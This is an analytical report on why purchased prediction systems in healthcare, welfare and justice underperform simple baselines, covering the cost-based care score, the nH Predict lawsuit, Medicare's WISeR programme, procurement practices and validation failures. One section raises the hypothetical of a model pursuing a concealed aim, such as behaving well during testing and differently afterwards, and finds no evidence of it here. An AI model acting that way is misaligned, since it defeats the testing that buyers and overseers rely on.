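Each warning score in the Yale comparison was meant to flag patients who were about to get worse. Many US health systems also use commercial software to choose patients for extra care, but one widely used score predicts how much each patient's care will cost rather than how ill the patient will be.

### A score that predicts spending

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms' scores to decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, cite industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. They studied one of the largest of these tools, using a teaching hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 black and 43,539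 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. The model behind it was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs, averaging $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients in the top 5% of scores. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure,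 anaemia and hypertension.

The score could predict cost equally well for black and white patients and still underestimate how ill black patients were, because their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients had less planned surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical barriers, such as transport and time off work, as well as bias among doctors and lower trust among patients.

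The number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to get a diagnosis. If black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

#### Accurate about cost and wrong about need

Two invented patients show how this happens. Rosa has five chronic conditions, including diabetes and kidney disease. She has no car and loses pay when she misses work, so she skips most specialist appointments. Frank has two well-controlled conditions, sees several specialists and is about to have a knee replaced.

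| | Rosa | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 5 | 2 |
| Predicted cost next year | $6,400 | $13,500 |
| Actual cost next year | $6,000 | $14,000 |

Both predictions are within 7% of the actual cost, and the model correctly ranks Frank as the more expensive patient. If the programme has one place left, Frank gets it, although Rosa is much sicker. A vendor that tested only the model's cost predictions would find nothing wrong. The same thing can happen to anyone who gets less care than they need, whatever their race.

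#### Changing the label

To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
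|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The group chosen by predicted illness had about 40% more of the chronic conditions than the group chosen by predicted cost, and nearly twice the share of black patients.

The paper's abstract gives a bigger increase in the share of patients above the cut-off who were black, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, and no model has this information in advance. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

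Doctors corrected very little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about the same as the 3.4% expected from a random draw. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness from the same bands would have raised that share to 6.4%. The doctors may not be to blame, because enrolment also depended on administrative factors missing from the data.

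#### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on national data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost. In a test on the company's data, not in a product in use, the new label cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They began an unpaid collaboration to build a better label into a future version.

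The evidence suggests that developers mistakenly used cost as a proxy, not that they had a hidden aim. Cost was the industry's usual label, and nonprofit and government developers used it too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Cost was also a defensible choice, because health systems partly want these programmes to save money.

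Total cost was a poor label even when the goal was to save money. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and the model trained on avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for more of those costs than the patients selected by the model trained on total cost.

### Why a model with fewer predictors found more sick patients

A buyer without good data on illness can't switch the label from cost to illness, but removing some inputs can help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They used the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy.

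The researchers trained two models to predict future cost. The larger one used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographics such as age, sex and race. The smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients. It also selected more black patients.

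Suppose patients with five conditions, like Rosa, cost $12,000 a year on average, and patients with two, like Frank, cost $5,000. A model given only their illnesses predicts $12,000 for Rosa, twice her actual cost, and $5,000 for Frank, about a third of his. These predictions are very inaccurate, but they rank the sicker patient first. If the model is also given each patient's spending from last year, it can account for Rosa using little care and Frank using a lot. Its cost predictions become accurate, but it now ranks Frank above Rosa.

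Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let *N* be true need and *X* the predictors that both models use. *S* is the smaller model's prediction of the proxy and *L* is the larger model's. E means an average over all patients, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Then:

E[(*L* − *N*)²] − E[(*S* − *N*)²] ≥ −2 × E[Cov(*L*, *N* | *X*)]

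The left side is the error that the extra predictors add when the aim is to predict need. If, among patients with the same *X*, those with higher predictions from the larger model tend to have less need, the covariance is negative. The right side is then positive, so the larger model must be worse. An extra predictor that has no relationship with need once *X* is known can also add error, because it still moves the prediction towards the proxy.

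The same problem can affect reoffending scores trained on arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses location will correctly predict more arrests for that person, but may wrongly imply that they will commit more crime. The researchers illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Because they had to simulate the true offences, the exercise shows when leaving out location would help, but not whether it would help in that county.

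The gain came from removing predictors that tracked spending and access to care, and the model was still large, with 128 predictors. Simpler models aren't always better, since extra predictors would generally help if the proxy differed from true need only by random error. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), Nyarko advises researchers who have only a proxy to choose it carefully and consider leaving some data out.

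### nH Predict in Medicare Advantage

Some health algorithms are explicitly intended to save money. Whether the buyer discloses or conceals that aim, pursuing it is different from choosing a poor proxy by mistake. The company in the nH Predict lawsuit openly tries to control costs but denies using an algorithm to refuse care.

Members of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, can choose to receive their benefits through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The plan's income is based on an approved monthly rate per member, so it generally keeps more money if it spends less on care. UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller of these plans. Its sister company naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay and uses nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar past patients. Among other things, it estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing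 facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

#### What the plaintiffs allege

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, and that staff had to follow its rigid criteria or risk losing their jobs. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, the company promptly issued another denial.

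Part of the case draws on a news investigation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that staff had a goal, set out in internal documents, of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no discretion if the goal applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average over many patients, they could have extended some stays by shortening others.

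The plaintiffs also allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. This figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not the algorithm's error rate, though it is sometimes quoted as one. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the complaint's allegation that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that is the share of denials that patients appeal, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and, at 90%, 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials untested. As with Michigan's fraud findings, the cases people appeal may not be typical, so the error rate among the rest is unknown.

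#### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. The company says that about 122 doctors, called medical directors, make every denial after reviewing the patient's case and do not rely on nH Predict.

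The company says coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. They also use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. At that review, the coordinator either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director.

The tool could influence denials even if no doctor looks at its output, because its projection may affect when a patient's case is reviewed. A patient reviewed on day 14 could lose cover earlier than one reviewed on day 20. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, so the size of any effect depends on how often they depart from the projection.

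The prediction may also be flawed because the length of a past patient's stay could reflect when the insurer stopped paying rather than when the patient was well enough to leave. Allegheny's foster care label had a similar weakness, since it partly recorded the agency's own decisions. No independent test of nH Predict appears to be public, so it is unclear how much this affects its estimates.

#### What the court has decided

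In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process, partly because the alleged repeat denials would have made that futile. At this stage a court must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so it has not found that they are.

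On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce more documents, granting all or part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the order covers the tool's development goals and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, but doesn't decide the merits. In August, UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) and said no witness had yet given a deposition about the facts.

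So far, the evidence shows only a disclosed aim of controlling costs. UnitedHealth says in its filing that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending, and that regulators expect plans to limit unnecessary care. The plaintiffs also allege that the company told members that clinicians would decide, while in practice an algorithm did. That would be concealment, but no court has found that it happened. The documents on the tool's design may provide better evidence either way.

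### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order too many services. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, explains that the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model is meant to address this problem, but argues that it delays necessary care instead. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the model on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

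Patients in those states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Six private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes the Government Accountability Office's finding that CMS calculates the companies' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The companies can therefore earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay.

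That payment formula also uses a proxy for what CMS wants, which is to avoid paying for wasteful care. The formula counts unpaid claims whether or not the patient needed the treatment, so a wrongly denied claim that nobody contests can bring in money, as with Michigan's penalty revenue.

#### The safeguards

Under Medicare's WISeR, a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS says clinicians determine any recommendation not to pay and WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers.

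Losing the payment is a weak deterrent if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each request that Medicare doesn't pay, and one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins. The company would earn $9,000 from 100 wrong refusals, $10,000 from 100 correct ones, and nothing from 100 approvals. To remove the profit from wrong refusals, CMS would also have to fine the company $900 for each successful appeal.

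Clinician review could prevent wrong refusals, but its value depends on how much time reviewers have and whether they are free to disagree with the software. CMS can also step in directly, as it did early in the programme.

#### Results in 2026

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. Hanson reports that a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made these letters public in October. The letters are good evidence of early problems because they come from the agency that runs the programme, though they also show that CMS was checking the companies' work.

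EFF had already released about 1,000 pages of records in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) found doctors and patients who described the programme as "horrendous", while federal officials said advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

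These accounts are better evidence of delay than of wrong decisions. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. That wait is hard to defend, but the number of denials means little without the number of requests and an independent judgement of how many were correct. It is also unclear how much of the trouble AI caused, since a slow or understaffed office could produce the same backlogs.

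CMS openly stated that WISeR aims to cut wasteful spending, and the basis for the companies' pay is public. The results have been much harder to obtain. In June, Democrats in Congress were still pressing CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), and EFF had to sue to get records. CMS could settle much of the dispute by having clinicians with no stake in the savings re-examine a random sample of denials, but no such review appears to be public.

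## Comparing the cases: incentives, validation and objectives

Outside suppliers built or helped build the first 13 systems in this table. The last five had no vendor, so they serve as a comparison group.

| System | Developer | Main tests | Outcome label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Northpointe | Outside researchers, 2018 and 2020 | New arrest within two years | Baseline: a tie with a two-variable formula |
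| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Eckerd and Mindshare | None public before use; press count of scores, 2017 | Death or serious injury of a child | Claim: thousands of impossible 90% scores |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | University team | Its developers, 2017 | Foster care placement or a new report | None against simple rules; live: wrong scores from a technical fault |
| Early Help Profiling System, Hackney | Xantura | The council's pilot, to 2019 | Household "at risk" | Live: few families the council didn't already know |
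| MiDAS, Michigan | Private vendors | The agency, 2016–17, after use | None; fixed rules | Baseline: 15% of automated findings held up, 56% with an investigator |
| Pondera fraud flags, California | Thomson Reuters | Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022 | Not public | Claim: $60 billion of fraud prevented, against the state's $10.5 billion |
| Rotterdam welfare model | Accenture, then the city | The city; Lighthouse Reports, 2023 | Any breach an investigation found | Small gain over random selection |
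| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Epic | Michigan researchers, 2021 and 2024 | Billing codes for sepsis | Claim and baseline |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | Epic | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | Sepsis-3 | None on AUROC |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Epic | Michigan, 2021; Yale, 2024 | Death or escalation of care | Baseline: roughly a tie with NEWS |
| eCART | AgileMD | Its developers, 2024 and 2025 | Death or transfer to intensive care | None |
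| Cost score for care programmes | A commercial manufacturer | Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019 | Next year's medical spending | None on cost; poor at finding the sickest |
| nH Predict | naviHealth | None public | Length of stay | Unknown |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | The city | The city, 2022–23 | Staff judgement that a case was worth investigating | Live: more investigations and a new bias |
| Housing benefit score, Britain | Department for Work and Pensions | Pilot, 2019; live figures, 2020–23 | Any recorded fall in or end to an award | Live: hit rate of 64%, then 37% |
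| English children's services models | Research organisation and four councils | The researchers, 2020 | Eight outcomes, such as entering care | All 32 models missed the pass mark |
| Wisconsin school warning system | State education department | Outside researchers, 2023 | Graduation on time | Baseline: little gain over school and district facts |
| Greater Manchester domestic abuse questionnaire | Standard police protocol | Outside researchers, 2021 | Later violence | Baseline: worse than the base rate |

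The common explanations for these gaps predict different patterns. If vendors' incentives were the main cause, the last five systems should have done better than the rest. If poor testing were the cause, a sound test would have revealed each gap before launch. If an institution or a model had a hidden aim, the errors should mostly have served that aim.

### What vendors disclose and what buyers ask

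Vendors usually get paid whether or not their predictions are right. Northpointe, for example, charged for COMPAS by the number of users. A vendor therefore has little reason to publish an accuracy figure that might put buyers off, unless the buyers insist on one.

Governments that ask for such figures often don't get them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, has a standard FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues examined the 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of these named a measure. Other vendors gave a number without supporting evidence, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on public data, which would have let buyers compare products. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest of three scores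 because they contained little or no relevant information. Vendors did much better at describing what their product was for.

In interviews, vendors said they feared that competitors would obtain technical details through public-records requests. Some had built their product on another company's language model and didn't know what data it was trained on. These reasons are understandable, but the buyer still lacks the information. Because the forms are voluntary and often public, vendors may tell buyers more in private than the forms show. The products included chatbots and tools for reviewing building permits, so the figures may not hold for risk scores.

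Many purchases never reach the stage where anyone would ask such questions. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities who dealt with technology purchasing or oversight. They found that most AI reached the cities without a competitive tender. Below a certain price, staff could buy a tool with a government purchasing card, sometimes without telling anyone else. Cities also used free services, joined contracts that other governments had negotiated, and accepted gifts, such as the predictive policing software that Palantir donated to New Orleans.

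A formal tender didn't guarantee a test of accuracy either. Cities usually reviewed software for security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, and assumed that it would work. That is reasonable for payroll software, but a risk score can run without faults and still predict badly. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system. When vendors did supply performance figures, staff often couldn't interpret them. One privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for statistics but couldn't tell whether the answers were good.

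#### Bundling, secrecy and lock-in

Bundling makes accuracy matter even less to the sale. COMPAS comes with case-management software, and Epic's warning scores are part of the records system that a hospital uses for nearly everything. No hospital would choose that system based on the AUROC of one alert. Johnson and colleagues also found that vendors added AI features to products that cities already had under contract, and sometimes refused to let the city opt out. In those cases, the city made no purchase decision at which it could ask for a test.

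Vendors often cited trade secrets when cities asked for basic information, such as error rates for different groups of residents. In one city whose policy required a review of AI purchases, an IT director cancelled one because the vendor called its model's performance "proprietary". But in other cities, the staff who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

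Contract terms were hard to change after signing, and cities rarely renegotiated them. When problems appeared, several employees regretted what they had agreed to. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but it was much harder to drop a feature embedded in software that the whole organisation relied on. Vendor lock-in can't explain every delay. Many hospitals kept version 1 of Epic's sepsis model for years although its replacement came from the same company, so the work of switching is a more likely reason there.

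Vendors also faced no obvious penalty for inaccuracy. The standard contract terms that Johnson and colleagues describe cover matters such as price, data security and data ownership, and none ties payment to correct predictions. Vendors often provided no evaluation after a system went into use. Staff in one city had to devise their own measures to find out whether a gunshot detection system was working.

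These interviews are better evidence of how purchasing works than of how often it goes wrong. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, the sample leans towards large cities, and they did not interview vendors.

#### What a buyer can correct afterwards

A buyer that discovers a problem may be able to change only what it does with the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this can achieve, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses purchased software to predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programme. The researchers couldn't experiment on the live system, so they trained a replica on the same records and treated it as a black box. They then applied six published methods that aim to make predictions fairer without changing the model.

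Before these adjustments, the replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. Two of the methods widened this gap. In the researchers' setup, both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, so they took even more international students off the at-risk list. One of them changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%.

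The other four methods helped little. One nearly equalised how often successful men and women were correctly identified, but it did so by predicting success for almost everybody, so it missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. Another gave all groups similar rates by flagging about half of all students, far more than advisers could meet. The remaining two changed few predictions or had little effect on the gaps.

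Knowing the local population helped in one case. When the researchers set one of the two misdirected methods to favour domestic students instead, the gap between the groups fell from 16 percentage points to under nine. But the method missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

The exact figures describe the replica, not the vendor's model, but they illustrate a more general limit. Adjusting a finished score mostly moves errors from one group to another and adds little or no information about any individual. A hospital using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model faced the same limit because it could change little besides the threshold.

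### The systems built without a vendor

The five systems in the comparison group did not do better than the rest. Amsterdam had no trade secrets to protect and nothing to sell, yet Smart Check failed in live use. Britain's housing benefit score performed far worse than in its pilot, and the Greater Manchester questionnaire did worse than a rule that treated every case alike. Two commercial products, eCART and version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, performed well. A performance gap can therefore occur without a vendor, and a vendor's involvement is not enough to cause one.

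The cases do differ in how easily outsiders could discover the failure. The English researchers set their pass mark before they saw the results, then reported that every model had missed it. Amsterdam stated its aims in advance and let journalists examine the outcome. Outsiders who sought similar evidence about the purchased systems in Illinois and Hackney got very little.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness, though. A civil liberties group had to obtain the figures on how Britain's housing benefit score performed in live use. The government made the scheme compulsory after two years of results well below the pilot's.

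Procurement incentives are thus a good explanation for why buyers discover weak predictions late, but they do little to explain why the predictions are weak. The comparison group is small and skewed towards organisations that were willing to let others see bad results. In-house systems that nobody has written about could be better or worse.

### How validation failed

The tests in these cases went wrong in five ways, and some systems suffered from more than one.

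| Failure | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The model learns to predict something other than what the agency cares about | Cost score; Smart Check; housing benefit score; Epic sepsis model, version 1 |
| Leakage | The inputs contain information about the outcome | Epic sepsis model, version 1 |
| Different population | The cases in use differ from those in the test or training data | Smart Check; Rotterdam; probably the housing benefit score |
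| Wrong unit of analysis | The test counts patients when staff deal with alerts, or the reverse | Epic's sepsis and deterioration scores |
| No published test before use | The buyer has only the vendor's word, or nothing | Rapid Safety Feedback; MiDAS; nH Predict |

A wrong label is the hardest of these to detect, because tests against the same label repeat the mistake. Finding it requires comparing the scores with a different record. Researchers compared the cost score with patients' illnesses, and Allegheny's developers compared their scores with hospital records of injuries.

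Leakage is easier to find if the tester counts only scores produced before staff began to act. A mismatch between populations should appear when the buyer runs the system on its own recent cases. The wrong unit of analysis can mislead a hospital about how many alerts its staff will face, though it doesn't make the model worse.

Poor validation is enough to explain what went wrong with MiDAS and the Illinois score, because even a basic check would have exposed the errors. However, Amsterdam and Britain tested their systems on real cases before launch, and the gaps still appeared. Testing on past cases can't rule out later changes in who applies or how staff respond.

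#### Developers who test their own tools

Who runs the test also matters. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) covers 104 samples from studies of nine widely used risk assessment tools, with 30,165 people in total. In 12 of the samples, the researchers included a designer of the tool. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that a tool flags a person who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags a person who doesn't. It was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in independent ones.

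Suppose a tool wrongly flags 30% of the people who don't offend. It would correctly flag 73% of those who do if its ratio were 6.22, and 57% if its ratio were 3.08.

This doesn't prove that designers distort their results, since they may train staff better or apply the tool more carefully than a busy agency would. The two sets of studies also covered different tools. None of the designers' samples involved the Level of Service Inventory–Revised or the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which together made up about a third of the independent samples. Two earlier reviews found no effect of authorship, though tool designers wrote one and supervised the other. None of the 25 studies with a tool's designer or translator among their authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest, which is harder to excuse.

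*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) also found that studies by developers and small studies typically reported higher accuracy. In independent studies of more than 500 people, AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Only one of those studies tested COMPAS. Just two of the 36 studies in the review reported calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

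Commercial interest can add to the problem. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* notes that the lead developer of one commercial tool, the TRAP-18, is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. The review does not suggest misconduct. Tools from public bodies need independent tests too. Fazel and colleagues found that OASys, used by the prison and probation services in England and Wales, had been validated only by its own developers.

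Some of the better results in the opening table deserve caution for the same reason. eCART's developers produced the evidence for it, and the developers of Allegheny's tool produced most of its accuracy figures. The results for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model are more convincing because researchers at hospitals, not the company, ran the main tests.

### Proxies, financial aims and a model's own aims

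"Hidden objective" can mean that a developer chose a proxy and forgot how much it differed from the real goal. The cost score is the clearest example, since a manufacturer that wanted to exclude sick black patients would probably not have helped researchers test a better label. The British and Amsterdam labels also look like mistakes, because the institutions' own staff spent time on needless checks as a result.

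An institution may also have an undisclosed financial aim, in which case its errors should tend to save or earn it money, and it should be slow to correct them. MiDAS fits this pattern in part, because false findings could bring in penalties and the agency was slow to stop them. But the agency later promised refunds, and carelessness under financial pressure would have produced much the same record as a deliberate plan. In the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs allege concealment and UnitedHealth denies it. Medicare has publicly stated the financial aim of its WISeR programme.

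None of these cases offers evidence that a model pursued a concealed aim of its own, for example by behaving well during a test and differently afterwards. For most of them, it is hard to see how this could happen, because the models are regressions, collections of decision trees or fixed rules, which always turn the same inputs into the same output. The two-variable formula for reoffending, for instance, consists of three numbers and cannot detect a test or form a plan.

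Smart Check behaved differently in its pilot than in the last round of testing, but its formula was the same, so the change must have come from the applicants, the staff or chance. Journalists could work out what drove Rotterdam's scores once they had the model. Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS or nH Predict in this way because the companies keep them secret, but what is known of both suggests they are ordinary statistical tools.

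This conclusion doesn't extend to everything governments now buy. Some vendors in the FactSheet study build on large language models, which are far more complex, and evidence about regressions can't show what such models might do.

### Limits on predicting people's lives

Perhaps purchased systems often do no better than simple ones because nobody could do much better. The best-known evidence for this is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used records on children born in large US cities around 2000. Given data on each family from the child's birth to age nine, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household suffered material hardship.

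The contest scored models by R², on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. They were only slightly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had chosen.

Six outcomes are too few to show whether this is typical. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. The researchers also fitted a one-input regression for each outcome, and the complex procedure improved on it by a median of only 0.01. The one-input regression did better for 31% of outcomes. Even among the most predictable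 tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06.

Some of the complex procedure's larger gains disappeared when the simple model included the right predictors. For teenagers' height, the complex procedure had an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a simple model that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine, the simple model also reached 0.62.

That sample had only 2,121 families, which favours simple models because complex ones need more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that avoided this problem. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, some using a survey and others using government records on about six million people. The main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV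 into one figure between 0 and 1.

| Data | Best model | Small demographic baseline | Stated intentions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Government records | 0.59 | 0.19 | Not in the data |

The best models scored about three times as high as the demographic baseline, so complex methods can improve predictions a great deal. But a single survey question, on whether and when people intended to have a child, was enough to achieve most of the best survey model's performance, and only 38% of the survey models did better than that question alone. More sophisticated methods didn't help with the government records either, where a language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning collection of decision trees.

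Sivak and colleagues also estimated that, because of chance in conception and pregnancy, even a perfect model could score at most between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and assumptions. Chance of that kind therefore explains only part of the shortfall, and the rest must come from missing information, weak methods or other kinds of luck. To look for such causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They suggest that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

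These limits convincingly explain some of the ties. COMPAS, the Wisconsin system and the English models all tried to predict events months or years ahead, and a few facts provided most of their predictive power. Age and past convictions probably play the same part in predicting reoffending as stated intentions do in predicting births.

Limits on how well outcomes can be predicted don't explain the other gaps. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had roughly twice the PPV of version 1 on the same patients, so version 1 was well below the limit. eCART clearly beat NEWS on the same hospital stays. The cost score predicted its outcome well but still selected the wrong patients. MiDAS made its errors about wages that people had already earned, which required no forecasting.

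### Local baselines and the choice of cases

Another possible explanation is that the baselines had an unfair advantage because researchers fitted them to local data. This is somewhat persuasive for COMPAS, since the models compared with it were all trained on data from Broward County defendants, and it may also apply to the simple sepsis regression from Michigan.

Local fitting, however, does not fully explain the baselines' advantage. NEWS uses fixed point values that British experts chose, with no adjustment for American hospitals, yet it beat Epic's Deterioration Index at all seven Yale campuses and came close to it at Michigan. Even when a baseline does benefit from local data, the comparison is fair if the buyer could have fitted the formula itself.

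The choice of cases is a more serious difficulty. Journalists, auditors and lawyers tend to investigate systems that have visibly harmed people, as in Michigan and Illinois, and a product that works is unlikely to make the news. A list of well-known failures will therefore make procured systems look worse than they are.

Reviews that cover every published test of a group of products are less exposed to this problem, and their results are more mixed. In the pooled tests of Epic's models, two models came close to the company's figures and three fell well short. Fazel and colleagues concluded that sentencing tools clearly do better than chance, but with only poor to moderate accuracy. They found no clear sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable studies.

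Selection can also hide failures, because a system that nobody tests can't be counted among those that failed a test. More than half of the vendors in the FactSheet study reported no results. Hackney's council learned that its system added little only because it ran a pilot for several years. Nobody appears to have tested a random sample of procured systems against a simple baseline, so the share that underperforms is unknown.

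## A pre-deployment test that would find the gap

A buyer can test for itself whether a vendor's product beats a simple formula. The test requires the buyer's own records, several months and an analyst with no stake in the sale. Most of the steps below come from the earlier cases, where researchers and auditors usually took them after the system was in use.

### Name the decision and check the label

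The buyer first writes down who will act on a flag and what they will do. "Choose which 500 of this year's 10,000 claims an investigator will check" is specific enough to test, unlike "predict fraud risk", because it sets the number of flags, when the score must be ready and which outcome would make a check worthwhile. A hospital that wants warnings before its doctors act should count only scores produced before they first order antibiotics or a culture.

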